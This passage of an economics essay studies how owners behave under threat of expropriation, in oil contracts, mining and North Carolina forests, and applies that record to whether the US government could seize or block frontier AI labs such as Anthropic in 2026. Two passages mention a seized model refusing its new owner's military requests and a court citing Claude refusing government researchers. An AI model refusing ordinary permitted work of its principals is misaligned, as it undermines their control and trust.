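Splitting the index into its parts complicates the oil result further. Extraction was faster in democracies, as expected, but also in countries with more assassinations and guerrilla warfare. Bohn and Deacon suggest that the type of government affects the risk to equipment, while unrest affects the risk to the oil itself, so companies hurry to extract it. They accept that other explanations are possible, and they seem to have arrived at this one after seeing the results. The forest estimate is also fragile,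 since a method that gives less weight to unusual countries halved it and left it statistically insignificant.

Still, the distinction between drilling and pumping could explain why the oil companies in Venezuela drilled less in the 1960s while pumping more. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* presents a model in which ownership risk can also either raise or lower extraction when several firms share a resource, as the companies near Tuxpan did in Mexico.

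Foreign companies keep returning to countries that have seized oil and mines before, which is strange if insecurity discourages drilling. Bolivia took over Standard Oil's business in 1937 and Gulf Oil's in 1969, and it expropriated foreign oil companies again in 2006. In data on 42 developing countries, Hajzler found that resources made up 35% of foreign investment in countries that had recently expropriated and 16% in those that had not.

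His explanation is that risky governments sell mineral rights cheaply to make up for the danger. In the 1990s, for example, Venezuela cut many royalties to 1%. He notes that this can't be tested properly because the terms of mining contracts are too hard to obtain. Having many foreign mines could also make a country riskier, since it has more to seize. And a large share of investment going to resources doesn't mean a large amount, because fear may have kept other investors away.

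### Protection written into oil contracts

An oil company can also respond to the threat of seizure when it signs the contract. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, studied 2,468 contracts for 1,167 oil and gas fields in 38 countries outside OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. They asked why some governments get steady payments while others carry most of the risk of a fall in the oil price.

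Suppose a field earns 40 when oil is cheap and 160 when it is expensive, and both are equally likely. A government that dislikes uncertainty would prefer to receive 50 either way, but this leaves the company with 110 when the price is high. If seizing the field would cost the government 80 in lawsuits and lost investment, it would come out 30 ahead by doing so. A contract that pays the government 10 in bad years and 90 in good ones also averages 50, but it leaves the company only 70 in a good year, which is less than a seizure would cost the government.

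But the company may not know what a seizure would cost the government. If the cost were 120, the steady contract would be safe. In Stroebel and van Benthem's model, the best contract can therefore include some chance of expropriation, because avoiding it completely would mean giving up too much insurance. Most real contracts add to the danger because tax payments rise roughly in a straight line with the oil price. The government doesn't get a larger share of the profits when the price is very high, which is when it is most tempted to expropriate.

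To compare contracts, Stroebel and van Benthem used a program from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that calculates what each government would receive at different oil prices, holding output constant. Payments varied less with the oil price in countries that had more to lose from a seizure, such as those that relied heavily on foreign investment, and varied more in countries with more experience of producing oil. The second result fits Vernon's argument about local learning.

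Stroebel and van Benthem call this evidence suggestive. A country with strong courts may also have good negotiators, who could win steadier payments for reasons unrelated to expropriation. The sample contains only signed contracts, so it omits countries that companies avoided. The model also starts from fields already in operation, so it can't show whether the threat of expropriation reduced investment.

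High oil prices do seem to lead to seizures. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* found that between 1960 and 2002 governments were more likely to nationalize oil companies when prices were high and political institutions were weak. Because one small country can't set the world oil price, the link with prices is easier to interpret as cause and effect than a comparison of political systems. That interpretation is less convincing for large exporters in the 1970s, whose takeovers and production decisions may have helped raise the price. Oil prices also give companies a public, though partial, warning of expropriation.

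FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) describes research that makes a stronger claim about cause. The researchers argue that military threats from the oil companies' home countries once made expropriation impossible. When that protection ended, seizures increased, and companies responded by "backloading" their contracts, shifting the government's benefits to later years. For example, a company might pay a government 10, 30 and 50 over three years instead of 30 a year. A government that broke the contract after the first payment would then give up 80 rather than 60.

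A change in the world order lets researchers compare the periods before and after it, a comparison most of the other oil studies lack. But companies were not fully protected even before the change, since Mexico nationalized British and American companies in 1938 without being invaded. Oil prices and the role of state oil companies also changed greatly in the 1970s. The causal claim therefore depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of the new threat from the effects of other changes.

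### Hidden profits and cash

Economists have also tested whether firms under threat of expropriation disclose less. Art Durnev and Sergei Guriev studied 72 industries in 51 countries over 16 years. They found that companies in industries whose profits follow the oil price became less transparent when oil was expensive and property rights were weak. They also found that these industries grew more slowly, because investors who can't see a company's results are worse at deciding where to put their money.

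This is better evidence than a simple comparison of countries because Durnev and Guriev could compare industries within the same country, under the same courts and government, as the oil price changed. But a company with unusually high profits may also want to hide them from tax collectors, unions or rivals. The results show that companies reveal less when they have more to lose, but it is harder to tell whom they are hiding information from.

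Cash is easy to move abroad but also easy for officials to take. Caprio, Faccio and McConnell (2013), in *Sheltering Corporate Assets from Political Extraction*, studied more than 30,000 firms in 109 countries and found that firms held less cash and other liquid assets where politicians were more corrupt. They argue that firms put their money into property and equipment, which are harder for officials to take.

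This is consistent with the obsolescing bargain because the assets at risk depend on who is taking them. An official looking for a bribe wants cash and has no use for a smelter, but a government that plans to run the industry wants the smelter. A firm that buys equipment to protect itself from petty corruption may therefore be more exposed to nationalization.

Caprio and colleagues found a correlation, but corrupt countries differ from others in many ways that affect how much cash a firm needs. Research described on LexBlog instead used a sudden legal change, the US Supreme Court's 2016 McDonnell decision, which narrowed the definition of official corruption and made it harder to prosecute politicians for taking favours. The researchers found that exposed firms held extra cash afterwards, and they compare the arrangement to a protection racket. They also found limited evidence that these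 firms received larger subsidies in return. Firms may hide cash from officials who would simply take it, but keep some available for those who offer something in exchange.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

The clearest evidence of owners degrading an asset before a restriction comes from the pine forests of North Carolina. The US Endangered Species Act prohibits damaging the habitat of a protected animal, even on private land. The restriction applies only if the animal lives there, so a landowner can legally cut suitable trees before it arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines and can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. In the 1980s, leaving enough forest for one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber (at mid-1990s prices), and the law provided no compensation.

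In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) followed 1,199 forest plots between surveys in 1984 and 1990. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot and tested whether owners with more colonies nearby were more likely to cut their trees. They allowed for the age, species and value of the trees and for growing conditions. The table gives their estimates of the chance that an owner would cut a plot between the surveys.

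| Age of the trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28% | 34% |
| 50 years | 44% | 51% |
| 70 years | 61% | 68% |

Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael doubt that everyone cut slightly early. The average would have fallen by the same three years if only a tenth of owners had cut at 40 years instead of 70. One landowner, Ben Cone, is known to have shortened his cycle from 80 years to 40.

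The total effect was modest. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of suitable forest, at most 1.6% of what the region had in 1984. That land might have supported 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. They couldn't estimate how much habitat the law had saved on land where the birds already lived, so they don't claim that the law did more harm than good.

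This is stronger evidence of causation than the oil studies offer, because the owners lived under the same law and sold into similar markets but faced different risks. But it isn't an experiment, and most of the areas with many birds were in one district, the Sandhills, which could differ from the rest of the coastal plain in ways the data don't capture. The effect was also not statistically significant for colonies within five miles, where the risk should have been greatest. Lueck and Michael suggest that restrictions may already have stopped some of those owners from cutting.

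*Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), an earlier version of the research, found that timber companies responded to the risk but other private owners didn't. Lueck and Michael (2004) found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. In between, the government had roughly halved the forest it required for each colony and started Safe Harbor, a program under which owners who protected the birds already on their land would face no further restrictions. The timing suggests that a credible limit on future demands can stop owners from acting early, although other conditions may have changed too.

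Owners sometimes respond to a threat by investing faster instead of running an asset down. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, found that landowners developed land about a year sooner when they expected limits on building to protect habitat. They sped up because they could finish building before the limits applied. The value of the affected land also fell when the government published its habitat map, which suggests that buyers took the threat seriously.

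The comparison with expropriation is limited because these landowners expected to lose the use of their trees but not the title to their land. They could also sell the timber at once for its full price, which a mining company can't do with a shaft. The woodpecker study is more relevant to assets that an owner can quickly sell, and it shows that owners may act early even in a country with secure property rights.

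### Knowledge-based firms

None of these studies measures what a knowledge-based firm does while it expects a seizure. Caprio and colleagues used a sample broad enough that it probably includes some software companies, but a firm's cash holdings don't show whether its engineers have left the country.

Part of the difficulty is that wells and trees are easier to count than transfers of knowledge. A survey crew can return to the same plot six years later and see whether the pines are still there. Copying a design leaves the original in place, so the company's output and accounts may not change. Public registers often record the transfer of a patent, but companies also move patents to save tax, and an engineer may move abroad for a better salary.

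Researchers would also need similar firms that faced different levels of risk, and they might find them using the American rule that affected Nexperia. A study could compare companies just above the rule's 50% ownership line with companies just below it, and check whether the first group moved more patents and staff once the rule became likely. It would have to exclude companies whose owners had sold shares to get under the line. It would still measure the response to sanctions, and a firm that expects to lose its foreign suppliers may behave differently from one that expects to lose its property.

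## What AI labs own and how far the US government could hold it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Labs in the United States depend on data centres that are nearly as hard to move as a copper mine, and on software and staff that could cross a border as Yandex's did. By November 2026 the US government had threatened one lab, Anthropic, and restricted its business, but had not seized any. The government has strong legal powers to stop a lab from leaving the country and much weaker ones to take it over.

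Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, so outsiders know more about its commitments than about those of most other labs. The table gives rough judgements about what such a company has.

| Asset | How sunk it is | How fast it could leave the country | What it would be worth to a government that seized it |
|---|---|---|---|
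| Data centres and chips | Buildings almost entirely; chips less so, because other firms want them | Years to build replacements abroad | Most of its value, until better chips arrive |
| Computing contracts | Largely, because most require payment regardless of use | The capacity stays where the supplier built it | Useful capacity, with the bills attached |
| Model weights | The training cost is sunk | Hours or days | Full value at first, much less within a year |
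| Code and research results | The research cost is sunk | Hours or days | Limited without people who understand them |
| Staff | Hardly at all | Days for one person, months for a team | Nothing, if they resign |
| Customers | Partly | They can switch supplier | Falls if the models fall behind |
| Legal domicile | Hardly at all | Months, on paper | Formal control of the company |

### Computing power

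Anthropic rents most of its computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and internal use. If Anthropic lost its data centres, it might find enough capacity elsewhere to keep selling some of its existing models, but it would struggle to build the next one.

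The company has promised to spend far more. In September CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, put the total at $518 billion or more. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against comparing the two totals, because the larger one includes spending that may never happen. The latest figure, from an amended prospectus of 2 November, is about $895.4 billion of committed purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

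The next table shows the largest contracts. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The SpaceX terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The Broadcom figure and the end dates for Google and Microsoft are from the September draft.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
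| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | – | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | About $114.5 billion | 2033 | Mostly not; it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft fails to correct a material breach |

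Anthropic must pay these commitments whatever it does, so they affect its choices in the same way as sunk costs, though it hasn't yet spent most of the money. Suppose it moved abroad after spending $30 billion of the $110 billion it has promised Amazon. Under the terms that Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes, it would still owe the other $80 billion even if it never used another Amazon chip. If the US government then cut off its access, lawyers would have to argue over whether it still had to pay.

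The SpaceX contracts are the main exception. Their non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, so either side could end them by the end of June that year. Anthropic expects to be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month by then, and it could lose this large supplier at short notice.

Unlike a mine shaft, AI chips have many potential buyers. The essayist jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, says in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a competing lab would immediately know how to use new chips, and that the government could reassign existing capacity within weeks if the new user could run it. A seized data centre would therefore keep much of its value.

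Moving the chips abroad would be far harder. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from an AI safety group, notes that smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a lab would have to move millions. The lab would also need somewhere to put them. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, counts about a million Amazon chips coming online for Anthropic at one American project, compared with roughly 57,000 in the European Union's entire public network of AI computers. The comparison is crude because chips differ in power, but adjusting for that is unlikely to close such a large gap.

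Anthropic is also starting to acquire more of its own infrastructure. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide land, electricity and data centre staff while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Lease payments over five years come to $125.2 billion before interest. The plan makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, but ties it more closely to particular sites.

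### Weights, code and research results

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run it on suitable chips. The cost of producing them is sunk, like the cost of building a mine, but they are files that someone could copy to another country in hours or days. A government could take a copy while the lab kept using the weights, and sending a copy abroad wouldn't stop the government from seizing the one left behind.

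A seized model soon falls behind newer ones. jhallard, an insider relying on judgement rather than measurement, estimates that within a quarter it would no longer be among the best commercial models, and that within a year it might be worse than what capable hobbyists could run at home. He accepts that some military users prefer reliability to the newest model, but thinks small advantages matter a lot in areas such as cyberwarfare.

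The model might also refuse some of its new owner's requests. In jhallard's hypothetical escalation, the Pentagon obtains Anthropic's latest model without the disputed terms of service, but the model still refuses to help with work it classifies as automated killing. Those refusals come from training, so officials can't remove them by changing the contract. They would need people who could retrain the model without damaging its other abilities. If they demanded a retrained model from Anthropic, the company could argue that nobody can force it to supply a product that doesn't exist.

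Code and research notes are as easy to copy as weights but harder for outsiders to use. Improvements that work with one lab's model design may not work with another's. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across four families of chips, so that it relies less on any one supplier. This gives its own engineers more flexibility but probably makes the operation harder for anyone else to run, like Eaton and Gersovitz's inflexible plant.

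### Staff and tacit knowledge

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. A government could replace the directors or shut the offices, but it couldn't make researchers work eighty-hour weeks for an employer they disliked.

This matters because labs have no settled method for building a better model. jhallard writes that researchers choose settings on partial evidence, and that experiments succeed or fail for reasons they don't fully understand. Much of what they learn is tacit. Many of the best researchers are already rich, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. jhallard expects that under coercion, researchers would first work more slowly and write more cautious messages. Then a few important people would resign, and each resignation would force a reorganization.

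His main evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers from competitors with enormous pay packages but hadn't regained a place among the top American labs when he wrote in 2026. This supports the claim that a group of experts is less productive outside the team it came from. Anthropic is evidence against this claim, since senior staff left OpenAI to found it and built another frontier lab. A small group can evidently carry enough knowledge to start again if it can get money and chips.

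Redwood Research is more doubtful about how much people could take with them. It thinks individuals would probably remember too little to compete with American labs if they had to leave the weights, code and chips behind. The two essays can be reconciled, because a team can't train a frontier model without computing power, and a government that had the computing power but lacked a good team would probably train a worse one.

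Tacit knowledge also protects the researchers who hold it more directly than it protects the shareholders. The company's owners can't use it as a defence if staff agree with the government in a dispute or prefer a competitor's offer.

### Customers and legal domicile

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. These customers are free to leave, so a government that took over the business would keep them only while the company's models stayed competitive. Foreign customers might leave sooner if they didn't want to give their data to the US government. Anthropic also doesn't fully control its access to customers, since 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

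Changing a company's legal home is mostly paperwork. But a lab that copied ExxonMobil's Dutch restructuring would gain much less than ExxonMobil did if its chips, customers and executives stayed in America, because American law would still apply to nearly everything it needed.

Selling shares in the United States has tied Anthropic more closely to the country. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion from the offering, or $107.3 billion including a private sale to six technology companies. Together with the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, that would cover about 27% of its purchase and lease commitments. The rest will have to come from revenue, lenders or more investors.

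### What the government did to Anthropic in 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make the company change its terms. The government has mostly used the act to direct factories and raw materials, and how it would have applied to Anthropic remains unclear, according to jhallard.

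Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The designation allows the Pentagon to bar a company's products from its own contracts and from its contractors' work on them. Even the earlier threat would have fallen well short of seizure, because it concerned what Anthropic had to supply and would not have changed who owned the company.

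Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked one designation along with President Trump's ban on federal use of Anthropic's products (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). She vacated that designation on 27 August (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*). She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

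On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court read this second law as not requiring a bad motive. The judges accepted the Pentagon's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, and cited an instance when Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency.

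That designation was still in force in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials had urged the judges to reconsider. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the court to refuse on 18 November. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) advises contractors that they may have to find and report their use of Anthropic's products on government work, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

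The law firm also worries that a government might use the ruling's reasoning against other companies it disliked, because any software supplier that can update its product has some ability to change how the product behaves.

Leicht wrote soon after Hegseth's announcement that the government was trying to derail or even destroy Anthropic as the company prepared to sell shares. If so, it hasn't worked. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, and the offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, not counting shares that investors and staff could still acquire. The government also kept using a version of Claude after the designation. Its behavior looks more like that of a customer trying to force better terms than that of a state preparing to take over the business.

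In June the government also restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. That month, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, warned that the government could shut the company down. Such a restriction can affect private users who have nothing to do with the Pentagon, so it could hurt the company more than losing government contracts. It doesn't give the government shares or the right to run the company, but the power to decide who may use a product could become a means of creeping expropriation.

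The US government has bought a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, a precedent for the equity stakes it has been said it might take in AI labs. At the offer price, 10% of Anthropic's existing shares would have cost about $110 billion. That stake would have brought little control, because the seven co-founders direct a special share with 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company and has no votes or board seat. To gain control, the government would have to change the company's voting rules by law or persuade the founders to cede it.

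jhallard describes how it might persuade them. In his scenario, political conflict lowers a lab's valuation and makes it harder to raise money, while its computing bills keep falling due. The government then guarantees the debts in return for board seats. It gets control without seizing a single chip, but only after helping to cause the crisis. Anthropic's successful share sale makes this less likely in the near future, though its commitments are now so large that a long fall in revenue could bring the danger back.

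### Blocking an exit and taking a company

Redwood Research argues that Washington could stop a lab from leaving much more easily than it could nationalize one. Export regulations already cover AI chips, and the president can change which items they control. A company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it doesn't sell them. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows him to freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign interests during an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks the act could cover money, equipment and model weights.

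Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and people who broke the rules could go to prison. To nationalize a lab, though, the president would need Congress's consent under existing precedent, and Redwood says the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed a seizure have expired. Officials would also have to run the lab after seizing it, whereas blocking an exit requires them to stop certain shipments and payments.

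One objection is that the government has let American companies sell advanced chips to China and build data centres in the Middle East. Redwood replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American firms, and that Washington can stop future sales. A departed lab would be much harder to bring back. This is a good answer for a sudden and public departure, which would embarrass any president, but it is less convincing for a slow one, because each new foreign data centre can look like ordinary business.

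The legal position of model weights is another weak point. Redwood says moving a lab's intellectual property would be illegal, but that depends on an order that covers it. Before such an order, a lab might be able to send a copy of its weights abroad lawfully, much as Mobil's restructuring worked only because it came before the dispute. But a copy of the weights wouldn't be enough to move the business. Redwood also argues that a ruling against Trump's tariffs doesn't limit the president's power to block an exit, because tariffs are taxes and an export ban is a restriction, a distinction that courts could test.

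A lab could also move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres in America. Leicht doubts this would help, because the government could restrict remote access to American computers as well as exports of chips. Redwood thinks such a lab wouldn't really have escaped, since its suppliers would still have to obey American law. Even a lab with its own foreign data centres would need new chips within a few years, and the government could press chip manufacturers not to supply it by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software.

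People are the hardest asset for the government to hold. American researchers can join foreign companies such as Mistral, the French lab that former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded. The government is unlikely to respond to a few departures, but it might if a large group left together. China stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. Redwood's proposed powers, by contrast, cover property and transactions, and Redwood accepts that people could probably still leave with their private money.

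Leicht agrees that no country could attract a whole frontier lab soon, and thinks a public offer would harm Anthropic by making it look disloyal. He proposes that allied democracies instead attract a sizeable minority of American labs' computing and business. These countries could offer government contracts, investment and easier planning rules, and present the arrangement as support for American companies. Redwood expects even gradual attempts to leave would provoke a substantial backlash.

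The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Redwood mentions a Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, that would have required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. That rule would have allowed the sizeable minority abroad that Leicht describes. The US government may tolerate a lab that spreads its risks while keeping its main operations at home, and object only when the lab could operate without the United States.

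### Does the bargain obsolesce for labs?

The investors Vernon described started with the power to build somewhere else. A lab that needs millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars has less of that power, even before it invests. Its bargaining power comes mainly from being hard for the government to replace. Kobrin found a similar advantage among manufacturers that kept innovating.

Growing fixed investment should weaken the labs' bargaining position in one respect. Each non-cancellable contract makes it more expensive for a lab to stop work or move, so a government can impose worse terms before the lab would rather leave. This is an inference from Vernon's theory. Nobody has measured how such contracts affect a lab's dealings with Washington.

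The contracts also create allies. Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both expect large payments from it, so they have strong reasons to oppose anything that would ruin the company. But like Kennecott's lenders in Chile, they might accept a change of control if the new management kept paying.

The result of Andersson's test, which compares running a business with taxing it, depends here on how far ahead the government looks. Suppose the government gets benefits worth 30 a year from a private lab through taxes and contracts. If it seized the lab, it would get 60 in the first year, but the benefits would halve each year as researchers left and the models aged. Over three years, it would get 105 from seizing the lab and 90 from leaving it alone. Over four years, the totals would be 112.5 and 120. Tacit knowledge would therefore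 protect the lab from a government that looks at least four years ahead, but not from one that looks only three years ahead or expects the first year to decide a war.

This calculation could change if AI systems do more of the research. jhallard calls employees' leverage a depreciating asset, because every frontier lab is trying to automate as much research and development as it can. The government might then do best to wait until the lab no longer needed the people a seizure would drive away. In the example, if automated research kept the benefits of a seized lab at 60 a year, the government would gain more from seizure than from taxation over any period.

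Anthropic has little choice about taking that risk. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The oil companies Vernon described also needed local engineers to run their fields, so they trained people who could later replace them.

How far automation will go is uncertain. jhallard thinks the last fifty people at a lab might prove irreplaceable and so keep a great deal of power. Fifty people could also leave the country more easily than a staff of thousands. But automated research would need even more computing power, which the government can already prevent from leaving, and officials could copy the software directing the research.

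Automation would also leave fewer people making the decisions. jhallard argues that governments are good at pressuring executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability, but much worse at managing hundreds of researchers who can resign. At Anthropic, a majority of seven people already directs the controlling vote.

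## What the record predicts AI labs would do before a seizure

In a forced consolidation, a state merges private AI labs into one entity under its supervision, against the will of some owners. If American labs came to expect this, the earlier cases suggest they would look for powerful allies and avoid long commitments, and some of their best researchers would leave. Labs would be much less likely to move abroad entirely or spoil their own models. Their conduct in 2025 and 2026 matches only some of these predictions, and ordinary commercial motives can explain most of the matches.

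The percentages in the table are rough judgements of how likely a lab would be to act this way if its leaders expected consolidation within about two years. The ten earlier cases, mostly in mining and oil, are too few to support more exact figures.

| Prediction | Closest earlier evidence | Visible sign | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter computing commitments | Oil companies in Venezuela cut exploration long before their deadline | New contracts that the lab can cancel within a year or two | 60% |
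| Lower total spending on computing | Kennecott put little new money into El Teniente | The lab's spending falls while its rivals' spending rises | 20% |
| More computing and legal entities abroad | ExxonMobil's Dutch company and Yandex's foreign units | Foreign sites large enough to train new models, or foreign subsidiaries that own patents | 50% |
| Departures of key staff | Many of Yandex's engineers left Russia | Several senior members of one team resign within a few months | 50% |
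| Less disclosure | Companies revealed less when oil was expensive and property rights were weak | Thinner risk reports and less access for government testers | 40% |
| Contracts that give outsiders a stake in the lab's independence | Kennecott's loans and supply contracts | Lenders or customers can withdraw if control of the lab changes | 80% |
| Faster use of existing models | High-grading in mines and early logging in North Carolina | More computing goes to customers and less to research | 30% |
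| Public release of model weights | None | A lab that has sold only access publishes its best model | Under 5% |

### Spending on computing

A threat of seizure matters most for projects that pay back slowly. Suppose a lab can spend 100 on a building that earns 12 a year for fifteen years, or 100 on chips that earn 60, 40 and 20 over three years. With no threat of seizure, the building returns 180 and the chips 120. If there is a 10% chance each year that the government takes the asset, without compensation, just before that year's income arrives, the building's expected return falls to about 86 and the chips' to 101. The lab would still buy the chips, but it would rather have another company own the building.

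Total spending is less likely to fall, because labs compete closely and their models age fast. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A lab that skipped a generation of chips could lose its customers well before any government acted, whereas Kennecott could leave ore in the ground and mine it later.

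Anthropic has behaved like a company that fears its rivals more than its government. Its computing commitments grew by hundreds of billions of dollars between the September draft of its prospectus and the November version. The two totals may not count exactly the same things, but a company running down its business would hardly commit so much money. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, instead reads the listing papers as those of a company rightly worried about regulation. The SpaceX contracts, which either side can end at short notice from early 2027, are closer to what a threatened lab would want, but they would also suit any company unsure how fast its revenue would grow.

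### Offices and computers abroad

Most of the talk about moving Anthropic has come from governments that want to host it. In April 2026, after the Pentagon dispute, British officials prepared proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, with shares trading in both Britain and the United States. Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report, says Anthropic then had about 200 employees in Britain, including 60 researchers. According to ServerNews' *Британцы пытаются «заманить» к себе Anthropic после конфликта с Пентагоном*, the British sources called a dual listing their "dream" but admitted it was very unlikely. Austrian politicians asked the European Union to offer Anthropic a "new home". In *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, Knudsen (2026) questions whether that plan is realistic.

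Anthropic expanded abroad. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) links the London expansion to the conflict in Washington. In October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the country's government on AI safety and model evaluation. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no headcount.

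Anthropic's expansion in London is hard to read as asset flight because OpenAI did much the same. OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research centre outside the United States, although the Pentagon had not listed the company as a supply-chain risk. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two companies racing each other for office space. If fear of Washington were the main cause, Anthropic should have expanded abroad noticeably faster than OpenAI. Their similar growth suggests that both wanted researchers and customers.

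Foreign offices are weak evidence that a lab is moving its assets abroad, because staff in London can use computers in America. Foreign computing capacity large enough to train a new model would be stronger evidence, as would putting patents under a foreign subsidiary without a clear tax reason. Anthropic's position on export controls counts against the prediction that it would move assets abroad. The Business Times reports that Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on technology exports, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. A lab planning to move its computing overseas would have little reason to want such tracking.

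Computing abroad would also expose a lab to a new host government. Leicht presents this as an advantage for America's allies, because a host country could shut down the data centre on its soil if the lab broke a promise to supply its latest models. In Vernon's terms, the lab would start a second obsolescing bargain. It might still be safer overall, since no single government could take everything, but part of its business would depend on French or Canadian politics.

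Leicht also thinks a foreign offer gives Anthropic no extra bargaining power, because officials in Washington know the company can't leave. The hold-up model implies the same, since movable equipment increases a company's share only if the company can actually move it.

### Lawsuits and compliance

When it came under pressure, Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designations but otherwise mostly complied. In June it turned off access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with an export-control directive. On 30 June it said it had permission to restore access after addressing officials' safety concerns (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*).

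Most foreign owners in the earlier cases sued after losing their property, and many had to look for a court in another country. An American lab can sue its own government at home before it loses anything, and a federal judge has already ruled for Anthropic in one of its two cases. This makes flight less attractive and litigation a safer prediction than anything in the table. But a lawsuit would be weak evidence that a lab fears seizure, because companies sue over much smaller matters.

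The episode is only a partial test of what a lab would do before a seizure. HackerNoon's *London Is Coming for Anthropic*, a strongly pro-Anthropic essay, describes an email that the government filed in court. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent it to Amodei the day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, and wrote that the two sides were "very close here." The essay concludes that the designation was a bargaining chip. If that is right, Anthropic was dealing with a difficult customer and had little reason to prepare for losing the company.

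### Key staff

Researchers can resign as easily after a takeover as before it, so they lose little by waiting to see what happens, whereas chips have to leave the country before the government closes the border. The cases therefore give more support to a wave of departures after coercion begins than to an early exodus. Some American researchers would leave sooner if they thought their government might stop them from travelling, as China reportedly stopped two founders of Manus.

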